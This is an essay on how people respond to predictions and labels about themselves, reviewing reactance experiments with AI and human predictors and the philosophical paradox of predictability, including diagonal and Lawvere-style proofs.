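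Naito and Shirado propose that people also feel a need to act consistently with what they expect themselves to do, so that the prediction and the act seem to belong together. They call this "predictive binding", and it doesn't require the predictor to be a machine. In a third study, 303 people read stories with a similar structure about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. They made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction.

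The experiments measure how people respond to believing that someone has predicted their choice, and in this case more of them behaved as if the prediction would be right. They do not test announced predictions, because participants could not see a prediction when they chose, so a contrarian had none to contradict. Naito and Shirado also never had a system predict anyone's choice.

In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. The prediction was always "only Box B" for half of them and always "both boxes" for the rest. In the second group, the share of people taking both boxes rose from 48.5% to 69.3%. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prediction. But these participants also kept finding Box B empty, and could have switched simply because taking both boxes earned them a dollar.

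The other half had a similar financial reason to switch to both boxes, because Box B was always full and taking both would have earned them $4 instead of $3. They were no more likely to take both by the end. Since they would have earned more by defying the system, their choices are better evidence that people will go along with a prediction than the rise among participants who found Box B empty.

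After five rounds of "both boxes" predictions, 30.6% of that group still took only Box B and earned nothing, double the rate with the random generator in the second study. Some may have been contrarians who had noticed the pattern and gave up a dollar to make the prediction wrong. But participants who kept choosing Box B still rated the system as better than chance, which is more consistent with continued trust in the prediction.

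### Living up to a label or acting against it

A label describes a person without specifying what they will do next, so people can respond to it in many ways. Wu, Cutright and Fitzsimons (2011), in *How Asking “Who Am I?” Affects What Consumers Buy*, gave 75 undergraduates a series of choices between products, many of them between a well-known brand and a shop's own version. They then told each student that these choices showed they were more or less brand conscious than average, but had assigned the labels at random. The students then made another series of choices and filled in a reactance questionnaire.

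Students low in trait reactance chose more brand-name products after reading that they were brand conscious and fewer after reading that they were not. Highly reactant students did the reverse. Giving students a label therefore tended to make it true of those low in reactance and false of those high in it.

Wu and colleagues estimated the effect of the "brand conscious" label as 1.41 for someone two standard deviations below the mean in reactance and −2.31 for someone two standard deviations above it. By interpolation, the effect is zero about half a standard deviation below the mean and only slightly negative for the average student. A researcher who had not measured reactance and looked only at the average effect might have concluded that labels make little difference.

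These estimates describe the extremes of a small sample. In a group of 75 people with normally distributed scores, only about two would lie beyond each of those points. The result for highly reactant students was only just significant (p = 0.05). The finding that the label's effect changes with reactance is better supported than the size of the effect at either extreme.

Three further studies compared students who see themselves as separate individuals with students who define themselves through their relationships. Wu and colleagues told 79 students that they had scored above 95% of their peers for excitement and above 70% for competence, or the other way round. The students then chose between *Business 2.0*, which a separate group had rated more exciting, and *Consumer Reports*, which that group had rated more competent. The relationship-minded students tended to choose the magazine that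 matched their better score, while the more individualistic students tended to choose the other one.

High-achieving students regarded the 70th percentile as an insult, so the individualistic students might have been trying to disprove the weaker score. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave another 58 students only the flattering score, and the pattern remained. A need for uniqueness doesn't explain the pattern well either. A student who wanted to stand out should have welcomed being told she was more exciting than 95% of her peers, yet the individualistic students moved away from that description.

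The individualistic students also rated their profiles as no less accurate than the others did. But in a separate group of 40, individualistic students were less willing to use the feedback when describing themselves. A person can apparently believe a label and still act against it. Wu and colleagues conclude that these students experience a label as a limit on who they can be. This is close to what the previous section called refusal of a category, and here it changed what people chose.

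The same distinction between belief and behaviour matters for the profiles that AI systems now write, such as those in Yun and colleagues' study. People may reject an entry because it is wrong, because it is unflattering or because they don't want anyone to define them. A count of rejected entries would mix these reasons, and it would miss anyone who accepted the profile and then acted against it. Wu and colleagues could separate belief from behaviour because they assigned labels at random, asked people how accurate the labels were and recorded a later choice.

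People may respond differently to predictions they make themselves, because there is no outsider to prove wrong. People who are asked whether they will do something socially desirable tend to overstate the likelihood, and are then more likely to do it.

### Advice and orders

Wu and colleagues cite Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) as evidence that people can feel that even a product recommendation restricts their freedom. Older experiments show how much the wording and the situation matter. *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms* (Eyres, 1974) describes a 1963 experiment by Weiner in which children ranked some toys and expected to choose one to keep. A week later, the experimenter told some of the children that another child had said they had to choose their favourite toy and no other. The favourite toy then fell in their rankings, but not in the rankings of children who heard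 no such remark.

The remark named the toy each child would probably have picked, so it resembled a correct prediction phrased as an order. The phrasing seems to matter. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and Sensenig, people chose between tasks for themselves and an unseen partner. Those whose partner sent a series of notes announcing what both of them should do resisted more than those whose partner stated a preference. After a single bossy note, resistance was only slightly higher than after a polite one. In an earlier experiment by Burton, people were somewhat more likely to oppose a partner's suggestion when they believed their choice of task would reveal their personality.

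Eyres ran two experiments on this kind of pressure and found little support for the theory that threatening more freedoms produces more reactance. In the second, people who received one overbearing message in favour of an opinion moved towards that opinion. When they expected more such messages, the conformity was weaker, and Eyres could not distinguish it from ordinary variation. A threat to future choices may therefore cancel out conformity without producing open defiance.

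In both experiments, people who received no message also moved away from the opinions they gave earlier. A researcher who compares people only with their own earlier answers could mistake this drift for defiance. Hannah, Hannah and Wattie's comparison of different accuracy claims avoids the problem, because drift should affect all their groups equally. But it doesn't show whether people who heard the low-accuracy claim defied the test a little, followed it or ignored it.

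The person giving the advice matters too. Wattie (1975), in *The effects of competence of recipient and source on response*, paired 80 volunteers with a partner secretly working for the experimenter, and gave them false scores on a task of social judgement. Volunteers resisted the partner's pressure only when they believed that the two of them were equally competent. This seems to conflict with the card experiment, in which people defied the more accurate test. This may be because the judgement task had better and worse answers, so it made sense to defer to a more skilled partner, while choosing between card designs was a matter of taste, so people had no reason to defer to anyone. However, each of Wattie's eight conditions had only about ten people, so the difference could also be chance.

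People's opinions of an AI system are weaker evidence of what they will do. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight applications, including a film recommender, a navigation system and a social media feed. Participants expected the most reactance from users of social media, perhaps because a feed relates to a person's identity. Drawing attention to the AI made no overall difference to how much autonomy they thought the user had. But they were rating someone else's experience and never saw a prediction about themselves.

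### How a determined minority can disappear from the results

People were most willing to oppose a prediction or a label when they had little to lose and the choice expressed their taste or character, as with the card designs and the magazines. When the predictions were hidden, in Naito and Shirado's study, many people instead chose as though the system would predict them correctly. The dictator game falls between these cases. People could see the prediction and were choosing with real money, and most predictions were still correct.

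Even so, anyone in the dictator game who wanted to make the prediction false could usually do it cheaply. In the no-prediction group, people whose gifts fell in the predicted range gave 46.8% on average, so many of them probably split the money evenly. After reading the prediction "between 51 and 100 points", someone planning to give 100 could have made it false by giving 101, which would have cost them one penny.

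Gorny and colleagues' measure would hardly have detected this. It records how far a gift falls outside the predicted range, so the extra point counts as half a percentage point. If one person in ten had done this, the average would have moved by 0.05 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the results. The measure also adds upward and downward deviations together, so the deviations of people who defied the prediction in opposite directions could cancel out.

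Counting correct predictions gives a better idea of how many people could have been contrarians. The classifier was right about 460 of the 754 participants, or 61.0%, which is close to its accuracy in testing. If the three main groups were equal in size, about five ninths of the participants saw a prediction. If a tenth of those who saw a correct prediction had deliberately proved it wrong, overall accuracy would have dropped by about 3.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.5 points for a sample of this size. The experiment therefore makes mass defiance unlikely, but a sizeable minority could still have been determined contrarians.

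A single choice also can't identify those contrarians, since a person may mismatch a prediction by accident or because it was wrong to begin with. Repeated choices could identify them. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin each evening to decide whether Vera's card will say "coffee" or "tea", and she believes the card is a real prediction. If she ignores the cards, she has a one-in-two chance of contradicting each one, whatever she likes to drink, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of contradicting ten in a row. If she were determined to contradict them, she would do so all ten times.

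## Why no prediction shown to a determined contrarian can be true

Someone who contradicts ten randomly chosen cards in a row will probably contradict the eleventh too. An announced prediction about such a person fails as a matter of logic, however good the forecaster's data and methods are. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) imagines a forecaster who claims to know every law of nature and the starting conditions of the universe. The forecaster predicts a person's voluntary action and tells her before she acts, but her policy is to do something other than what was predicted. Most people would say they could adopt such a policy and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

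### A single act

The argument about a single act has four premises:

1. The prediction reaches the person before she acts.
2. It names one act.
3. She has time to react.
4. She can do something other than the act it names, and she will.

If all four hold, the prediction is false, as either card is for the determined Vera.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express this as an equation. Let the act A and the prediction P each be 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A. A person who always defies the prediction she reads makes A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

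More information doesn't help the forecaster. Suppose the system has a perfect record of Vera's brain, and its designers have programmed it to post "coffee" whenever it can't find a prediction that would come true once posted. Anyone who knows this can work out that the card will read "coffee" and that Vera will drink tea. The system can compute this too, but if it posts "tea" instead, she drinks coffee. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) adds that a forecaster who refuses to answer or picks an answer at random also fails to predict correctly.

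A contrarian can defeat a forecaster without a complicated mind or free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green one. The box flashes red when someone feeds in the prediction "green", and green when the prediction is "red". Any device that turns two possible inputs into two possible outputs can do this.

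Some philosophers thought the result depended on who could calculate faster. The forecaster might secretly work out Vera's reaction to the card and revise the prediction, Vera might anticipate the revision, and so on until one of them runs out of time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we can end this race by setting a time for the prediction that leaves Vera long enough to respond. A system could be right by posting "coffee" just as Vera starts to drink it, when she has no time to switch, but that would hardly be a prediction.

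The argument does not require the card to name only one act. If Vera also has cocoa in the cupboard, she can falsify the card "coffee or tea" by drinking cocoa. She can falsify any card that rules out something she is able and willing to drink. She cannot falsify the card "coffee, tea or cocoa", but it gives no information if those are the only drinks in the house. Probabilistic predictions need separate treatment because *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that a fair coin flip is a consistent answer for a machine built to contradict its oracle.

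### Why most announced predictions survive

In everyday cases, the last premise usually fails, because people seldom care enough about defying a prediction to change their plans. Rummens and Cuypers use the example of a prediction that someone will help a neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. If he sees no good reason to stay at home, he helps, and the prediction is correct. They add that it would be strange to call him less free because somebody had foreseen that he would help. He is like the mild Vera, whose bonus for defiance is smaller than her preference for coffee.

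Sometimes the person wants to defy the prediction but can't. If the card reads "you will fall asleep before the end of the week", even a determined contrarian will probably fall asleep. In other cases the prediction never reaches the person. A supermarket can forecast how much coffee Vera's street will buy without telling anyone who lives there.

Ismael points out that forecasters can almost ignore their own influence when they predict the tides or the winner of an Oscar. In social life they often can't. Published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and traders act on each other's predictions. But reacting to a forecast doesn't necessarily make it false. Rummens and Cuypers also describe a "fatalist", who always does what he reads that he will do, so any prediction shown to him comes true.

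Dorst states in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that three conditions can't all hold together: a perfect forecaster predicts what a contrarian device will do, someone feeds the prediction into the device, and the device works properly. If any one fails, the forecaster and the device can exist in the same world without contradiction.

### A model that covers every message

A forecaster who posted a complete model of Vera instead of the name of a drink would face the same problem. The model would have to list the drink she would take on seeing each card the system might post, including the card on which the model is printed. Vera can find the entry for that card and take the other drink.

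Suppose there are three cards, A, B and C, each with a different model printed on it. The entries in bold are each model's prediction for its own card.

| | When Vera sees A | When Vera sees B | When Vera sees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of model A | **coffee** | coffee | tea |
| Prediction of model B | tea | **tea** | tea |
| Prediction of model C | tea | coffee | **coffee** |
| What Vera drinks | tea | coffee | tea |

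When Vera sees card A, she looks up model A's prediction for that card, finds "coffee" and drinks tea. She treats the other two cards the same way. Each model is wrong about the card it appears on and right about the other two.

Correcting the mistake creates a new one. If the designers reprint card C with "tea" as its prediction for itself, Vera drinks coffee when she sees it. Models A and B, which had correctly predicted tea for card C, are then wrong too. The designers could instead copy the bottom row onto a fourth card, D, but card D must also include a prediction for itself, and Vera will defy that one.

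The general proof uses the same steps. Let f(n, m) be the act that the model on message m predicts for a person who sees message n. Let α be the rule by which she chooses an act in response to the predicted one. For Vera, α(coffee) = tea and α(tea) = coffee. When she sees message m, she looks up f(m, m) and applies α to it, so her response function is

r(m) = α(f(m, m)).

The model on m is right about this case only if f(m, m) = r(m), which means that f(m, m) = α(f(m, m)). This requires α to leave the predicted act unchanged. For a determined contrarian, α leaves no act unchanged, so every model is wrong about the case in which she sees it.

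The proof works for any number of messages and acts. Every other prediction in the model can still be correct, because her response to message n depends only on what the model on n predicts for n. A forecaster who knows what each model predicts for its own message can fill in the model on m with her actual responses to every other message, without changing what she does when she sees m.

The result depends on α changing every act. The mild Vera takes coffee whichever drink is on the card, so α(coffee) = coffee, and a prediction of coffee is true even when she sees it on the card. If the kitchen has only one drink, α must map that drink to itself.

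Suppose a person choosing among three drinks picks tea when shown the prediction "coffee" and cocoa when shown "tea", but cocoa is her favourite and she still picks it when shown "cocoa". The system can then show her "cocoa" and be right. To make every prediction false, she must be willing to give up any drink she sees predicted, including her favourite.

### Cantor's proof and Lawvere's theorem

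Georg Cantor used this method in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite collections are larger than others. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* includes a translation of one of his proofs. Cantor considered all the functions that assign either 0 or 1 to every number between 0 and 1. He supposed that each function had a label z, a number from the same range, and wrote φ(x, z) for the value of function z at x.

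He then defined a new function g that takes, at each x, whichever value φ(x, x) does not. For every z, g differs from the function labeled z at the point x = z, so g can't have a label. If x is the card Vera sees, z is the card that carries the model, and 0 and 1 are the two drinks, then g is Vera's response function.

With three cards, there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign one of two drinks to each card, but only three models, so the list must leave out some response functions. With ten cards, there are 1,024 response functions and ten models. Cantor's proof shows that some are also missing from infinite lists, where counting no longer works. The proof gives a method for constructing a missing function, which Vera follows by looking up the prediction in front of her and choosing the other drink.

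In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted 2006), Lawvere proved a theorem that covers Cantor's argument and famous results by Russell, Gödel and Tarski. Lawvere worked in category theory, a general language for mathematical structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky restates the theorem in terms of ordinary sets and functions.

Suppose that every possible function from messages to acts appears as the model on some message. The theorem then states that every map α from acts to acts leaves at least one act unchanged. To prove it, take the function g(m) = α(f(m, m)). By assumption, g is the model on some message t, so f(m, t) = g(m) for every m. When m is t itself, this gives

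f(t, t) = g(t) = α(f(t, t)),

so α leaves f(t, t) unchanged. Lawvere describes the diagonal argument as the contrapositive of this theorem. If α changes every act, the list of models must be incomplete, and g is one of the functions it omits.

Yanofsky notes that the proof needs only g to be on the list, so it applies even to a forecaster who doesn't model every conceivable person. Suppose a system posts a correct model of someone who responds by the rule α(f(m, m)). The act that the model predicts for its own card must be one she still takes after reading the prediction, which makes it a fixed point of α. So the system can't post a correct model of her unless there is an act she won't abandon when she sees it predicted.

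Yanofsky also shows that proving a list incomplete doesn't require the diagonal. It is enough to contradict every model at least once. Suppose Vera responds to card A by defying model B's prediction for that card, to card B by defying model C's, and to card C by defying model A's. In the table, those predictions are tea, coffee and tea, so she drinks coffee, tea and coffee. No model predicts that sequence, so the list is incomplete.

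But each model is now right about its own card and wrong about the other two. Whichever card the system posts, its announcement comes true, though no model describes Vera correctly. She can ensure that no model on the list describes her correctly by defying predictions on cards she isn't looking at, but to make an announcement false she has to react to the card in front of her. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference really matters to these theorems, and it does matter to a contrarian who wants to prove the forecaster wrong in public.

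### Announcing that she will do the opposite

A card that states Vera's rule can be true, but it doesn't predict what she will drink tonight. Suppose the card reads "You will do the opposite of whatever act I name", and names no drink. This correctly describes how the determined Vera responds to the plain cards "coffee" and "tea". But she has no named drink to contradict, so she takes coffee, as she does with a blank card.

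To predict tonight's drink, the card must also name one. A card that reads "Coffee, and you will do the opposite of what I name" implies that Vera will drink tea. If she reacts only to the named drink, she drinks tea and the rule comes true. If she is a second-level contrarian, she works out what the rule implies and defies that instead, so she drinks coffee and the rule is false.

The system could allow for her second thoughts by adding "and then you will do the opposite of that" to the card. Each reversal switches the drink that the whole card implies. A third-level contrarian works through up to two reversals, then does the opposite of what she has worked out.

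| Card | Drink the whole card implies | First-level contrarian drinks | Second-level contrarian drinks | Third-level contrarian drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" | coffee | tea | tea | tea |
| "Coffee" with one reversal | tea | tea | coffee | coffee |
| "Coffee" with two reversals | coffee | tea | coffee | tea |
| "Coffee" with three reversals | tea | tea | coffee | tea |

A contrarian makes a card true when the number of reversals equals her level, which is how far she follows the reasoning. A system that knew Vera's level could therefore post a true card. This might work on real people, who have limited patience for such puzzles, but anyone one level higher would make the same card false.

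A contrarian with no fixed level can defeat all of these cards by reading each one to the end, working out which drink it implies and taking the other. A card with any finite number of reversals still makes one prediction about what she will do on seeing it, so the general proof applies. If the reversals go on forever, the card never implies a final choice of drink, so it makes no prediction. Rummens and Cuypers describe the same endless switching when a forecaster and a contrarian can both calculate infinitely fast.

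### What a third party can still predict

Despite the proof, Vera's neighbour can still make correct sealed predictions. The bottom row of the table of models correctly describes Vera's response function for cards A, B and C, and the neighbour can use it to choose which prediction to put in the envelope.

Ismael makes the same point about the box with the lights. The box is easy to predict when someone else supplies its input, but not when the input is the forecaster's own prediction. The forecaster then has to predict its own prediction before it can predict the box. Once it has done so, it has a reason to change that prediction, which gives it something new to predict.

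A forecaster can have the right answer and still be unable to announce it. Rummens imagines a machine that has correctly calculated what a person will do and stored the result in its memory. The stored prediction is a physical object and is true, but revealing it would make it false. The system in Vera's kitchen could likewise store "tea" while posting "coffee".

The fact that no prediction shown to a determined contrarian can be true is thus a weak basis for larger claims about human nature. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that this fact has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. The dispute goes back to Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*.

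*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes making AI safer by separating the task of making a forecast from the task of judging what will happen if people see it. It suggests asking a predictive system, which it calls Scientist AI, what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. A second copy of the system would then assess whether revealing the answer could cause harm, without altering the first copy's prediction.

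In Vera's kitchen, the first copy would forecast coffee, and the second would warn that posting this forecast would make her drink tea. Both would be right, but if the designers posted the second copy's warning on the wall, Vera would have another prediction to defy.

### When deliberation never finishes

Vera can look up a prediction in a printed table in a few seconds. If the model is a computer program, she has to run it, and it may never produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* discusses such "partial functions", which a mechanical process computes but may not finish computing for every input.

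Suppose Vera's deliberation is a computation and the system can post any program. One such program, v, reproduces her deliberation exactly, so given any message, it returns the drink she would take. When the system posts v, she runs it to find out what it predicts she will take after seeing v, and plans to do the opposite.

If the run ended with "coffee", she would drink tea, and if it ended with "tea", she would drink coffee. Either way, v would have failed to reproduce her. Since v does reproduce her, the run can't end, and her deliberation doesn't end either.

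This is consistent with the general proof, which assumed that every model gives an answer and that she always acts. Here, a run that never ends is a third possible result, and α leaves it unchanged because there is no answer to reverse.

Yanofsky derives the *recursion theorem* from the same scheme. The theorem is that, for any computable way of turning programs into other programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. If the transformation is "run the program and reverse its answer", that program behaves like its own reversal, so it can never give an answer for any input.

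Dorst compares the contrarian to a machine in Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could build a machine that used it to predict whether the machine itself would stop. The machine would run forever if the program predicted that it would stop, and stop if the program predicted that it would run forever.

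The philosopher Victor Gijsbers claimed that this kind of undecidability is behind every version of the contrarian puzzle. Rummens disagrees, because in some cases, such as Vera with her two printed cards, everyone can work out exactly what will happen. Endless deliberation is a problem only when the models are programs that may run forever.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that even a predictor guaranteed to finish within a stated time will be wrong about some experiment. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, then reverses the first binary digit of the forecast. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that the experiment can use its own description. Because the predictor always finishes, the experiment can always produce a result that contradicts the forecast.

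The experiment works only if the person can wait for the prediction, and a real person has limited time. Suppose Vera allows herself ten minutes to run a program and drinks coffee if it hasn't finished by then. A program w reproduces this Vera, including her deadline, and the system posts it. If w gave its prediction for this case within ten minutes, she would defy it, and w would be wrong. A correct w must therefore take longer. Her time runs out, she drinks coffee, and w eventually returns "coffee".

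So the system can post a true model of a determined contrarian if she can't work out its prediction before she has to act. Anyone who knows Vera's deadline and her default can also predict that she will drink coffee. But if the neighbour writes "coffee" in plain English at the bottom of the program, she can read it in time and will drink tea instead.

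## Whether a person can defeat a prediction they never see

If the neighbour seals the word "coffee" in an envelope, Vera can't read it before she chooses, but she may be able to work it out. If she knows what the neighbour knows about her and how the neighbour reasons, she can repeat the reasoning, reach the same word, and drink tea instead. Scriven argued in 1965 that nobody can predict such a person, even in secret. This claim is much stronger than the diagonal proof supports, since that proof only rules out true announcements.

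### Scriven's argument

Scriven began with predictions that nobody announces. When an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record, the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident. He may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. In another example, someone smirks and claims to know whether you will marry your girlfriend, so you know that he has made a prediction, but not which one. In the last example, you only suspect that he has made one.

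A person who doesn't know the prediction can choose at random. With n options, the predictor is then right with probability 1/n. If surprising the predictor is worth u to her and she likes all the options equally, a random choice gives her u(1 − 1/n) on average. Working out the prediction and defying it gives her the full u, which is u/n more. That difference is half the value of surprise with two options and a tenth with ten.

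Scriven calls someone "contrapredictive" if surprise is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. For Vera, that difference is 1, so the definition gives the same condition as before, that c exceeds 1. The argument also assumes that the neighbour reasons correctly. Applied to Vera, its premises are:

1. She must take one of at least two drinks, she is able to take either, and she chooses whichever she expects to be best for her.
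2. She is contrapredictive towards the neighbour.
3. She knows all the information the neighbour is using, and can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to make it.

"Information" here includes the laws, generalisations and skills that the neighbour relies on as well as facts about Vera.

Suppose the neighbour's information is correct and implies that Vera will drink tea. The neighbour then predicts tea. Vera has the same information, so she knows that the neighbour predicts tea, and she drinks coffee instead. This contradicts the assumption that she drinks tea. The same reasoning rules out coffee. Scriven concludes that the information either contains a mistake or doesn't imply any particular drink. Complete knowledge of Vera would contain no mistakes, so it would not yield a prediction. On this view, psychologists can never know enough to predict everything other psychologists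 will do.

The neighbour can still predict Vera's choice if she is wrong about what the neighbour knows. Suppose she believes the neighbour knows about her taste for coffee but not about her contrarian streak. She expects the neighbour to have written "coffee", so she drinks tea. A neighbour who knows all this writes "tea" and is right, because the third premise is false. Scriven advises anyone with such an advantage to save it for when the stakes are high, since using it is likely to reveal it.

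The same argument applies to a second neighbour who watches the first, if Vera also wants to defy the second neighbour and knows what that neighbour knows. But with only two drinks, she can't defy both neighbours if one predicts coffee and the other predicts tea. A third drink would let her defy both by choosing a drink neither had predicted. In general, a person can be sure of defying one fewer predictor than she has options.

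Some people object that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, because if we knew everything about a person, she would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After he has defied seven guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 128.

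The experiment supports the claim that a person can defy any prediction she hears. To defy a hidden prediction, she also has to find out what it is. The experiment doesn't test whether she can do that, because participants are told the prediction.

### Whether both sides can finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson identified an unstated premise of the argument in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). A predictor's failure shows that a person is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had everything a predictor could need. If the neighbour fails because she runs out of time, we learn only that she needed more time. So the argument must assume that the neighbour has perfect knowledge, makes no errors and can do enough calculation. Vera needs the same things to reproduce the neighbour's prediction.

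Both women could have the knowledge and the accuracy, so those cause no conflict. Calculation is different, because the amount each woman needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that some pair of amounts lets each woman finish her calculation, given the amount the other has. They see no reason to accept it, and think the conclusion it leads to is a good reason to reject it.

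An example shows how the premise could fail. Suppose that to predict Vera, the neighbour has to go through every step of her reasoning and then take one more, and that Vera has to do the same with the neighbour's reasoning to reproduce the prediction.

| Steps the neighbour can take | Steps Vera can take | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | The neighbour | The prediction is right |
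| 50 | 100 | Vera | The neighbour can only guess |
| 50 | 50 | Neither | Both can only guess |

For both the predictor and the person to finish, each would need more steps than the other, which is impossible. Shortcuts might change this. For example, if each needed only ten steps plus half of the other's total, 20 steps each would be enough. Lewis and Richardson claim only that the argument assumes, without support, that both requirements can be met together. They don't claim to know how the two requirements depend on each other.

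They think the assumption is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any given Vera, some neighbour could do enough to predict her, and that for any given neighbour, some Vera could do enough to escape. It can also mean that some neighbour and some Vera could both finish their calculations when they face each other. The first can be true even if the second is false, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others.

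Lewis and Richardson therefore accept the weaker conclusion that for every possible predictor there is some possible person it can't predict, but reject the stronger conclusion that there could be a person no predictor can predict. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem that every consistent system of a certain kind leaves some statement unprovable. That comparison fits the weaker conclusion better, because a stronger system may prove the statement.

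Suppose instead that Vera can postpone her choice for as long as her calculation takes. No neighbour with a fixed limit could then predict her. But if Vera can be unlimited, so can the neighbour. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. So if that premise is false, they both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson allow a person any limit, however high, but they don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Endless calculation would also change the argument, because under the third premise Vera finishes before she has to choose.

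Philosophers began debating the argument before it appeared in print. Suppes first read the comments in *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964) at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in May 1963. Rummens and Cuypers later cited him to support the view that everything in such a case is still fully determined, so nothing about it is essentially unpredictable.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

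Rummens and Cuypers find the mistake in the step from "the neighbour can't work out the answer" to "the information doesn't imply the answer". Information can imply something that nobody can deduce. Deducing it is a physical event, which may affect what happens next.

They make the point with equations. Let U be the complete state of the world earlier in the day. In a deterministic world, U fixes both the neighbour's prediction P and Vera's act A:

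P = g(U) and A = h(U).

An observer outside the world who knows U and the laws can make a separate prediction, P*, and set it equal to A. Nothing in the world depends on P*, so the observer can always be right. The neighbour is right only if P = A, but the laws fix both P and A. Requiring them to be equal adds a third equation for two unknowns, so there may be no solution.

So the observer's information implies which drink Vera will take, even if the neighbour can't work it out from the same information without changing the result. Vera can't defy the outside observer either, because the observer predicts what she will actually do, and to defy that prediction she would have to do the opposite of what she does.

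Rummens and Cuypers think it makes little difference whether Vera reads the prediction or works it out, because her act depends on the prediction either way, and that is enough to produce the conflict. But in their version, both sides can calculate as much as they need to. Without that assumption, the difference matters a great deal. Vera can read a card in a second, but to work out the prediction she may have to reproduce the neighbour's reasoning, including the reasoning about her.

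Ismael makes a similar distinction and observes that only the hidden version raises questions about who can calculate faster. Lewis and Richardson's objection is therefore a serious problem for the claim that Vera can defeat a sealed prediction, but it doesn't weaken the diagonal proof.

### What a predictor could know

Another response is that nobody inside the world could have complete information. Ismael points out that a list of past events, however long, settles the future only if it is complete. In Newton's physics, we could take any such list, add one more body whose pull affects Vera, and get a different future under the same laws. A predictor could keep collecting facts forever without learning that the list was complete.

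Relativity makes the limit more definite, because no influence travels faster than light. Suppose the neighbour makes a prediction at 8:00 and Vera chooses at 8:10. Light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, so an event on the Sun at 8:00 can affect Vera's kitchen by 8:10, but no information about it can have reached the neighbour by 8:00. Ismael concludes that deterministic laws do not let anyone inside the world predict everything, because some of the events that fix Vera's choice could not have affected the neighbour by 8:00.

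This limit is real, but it seems too general to explain why a contrarian is special. A solar flare rarely determines what anyone drinks, and the neighbour can predict other people's drinks without knowing about solar flares. Dorst makes a similar objection to explanations that appeal to imprecise measurement. We could build a contrarian device that turns on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor would need to know only roughly where the lever will be, so small gaps in the predictor's knowledge don't explain why the prediction fails.

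Other philosophers doubt that the predictor could always do the calculation. As Dorst explains, Richard Boyd suggested in 1972 that there may be no mechanical method for calculating the future from the laws, even when the laws determine it. A perfect predictor would be defeated in a world with such laws, but the puzzle would remain in a world with simpler laws, where the predictor could do the calculation.

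Gijsbers's explanation is also about computation, since he traces the puzzle to undecidable questions. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* accepts that his example is technically correct, but objects that it depends on artificial conditions and has little relevance to how people deal with each other.

Dorst rejects a different premise, that the predictor could know the laws of nature beforehand. According to Humeanism, laws summarise everything that ever happens, including what Vera drinks tonight, and don't cause any of it. Ismael had defended this approach in 2016, comparing a law to the fact that *Hamlet* is a tragedy, which depends on how the play ends and does not cause the ending. If the laws likewise depend partly on what Vera does, the neighbour may be unable to know them until she has done it.

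This answer is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that laws make things happen. It may also be unnecessary, since Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin argue that we need no further explanation of why a perfect predictor can't meet a working contrarian device. Dorst grants that there may be nothing more to say, but would still prefer an explanation if one exists, just as mathematicians look for proofs that show why a theorem is true.

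*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* argues that the puzzle comes from the rule for how the prediction must be communicated, and that it teaches us nothing about determinism. Its main example is a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that can go in either of two slots. In one slot the block holds up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. Anyone can see how the row works, but no one can signal a correct prediction, because the rules require a person to signal "it will fall" by putting the block where it holds the domino up, and "it will stand" by putting it where the domino falls.

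Nobody can signal a true prediction under these rules, because that would require holding the domino up and having it fall, or leaving it unsupported and having it stand. Nobody would take this failure as evidence that dominoes have hidden freedom.

This is a convincing account of the card on Vera's wall, but a prediction sealed in an envelope has no effect on what she does. The paper's other argument is more relevant to the envelope. No physical system, it argues, can fully predict its own future, even if it has no wish to defy the prediction, because the task is too complex for it. If the neighbour's prediction takes Vera's reasoning fully into account, she can reproduce it only by predicting herself, including the calculation she is doing. If the paper is right, she couldn't do that, and the third premise would fail.

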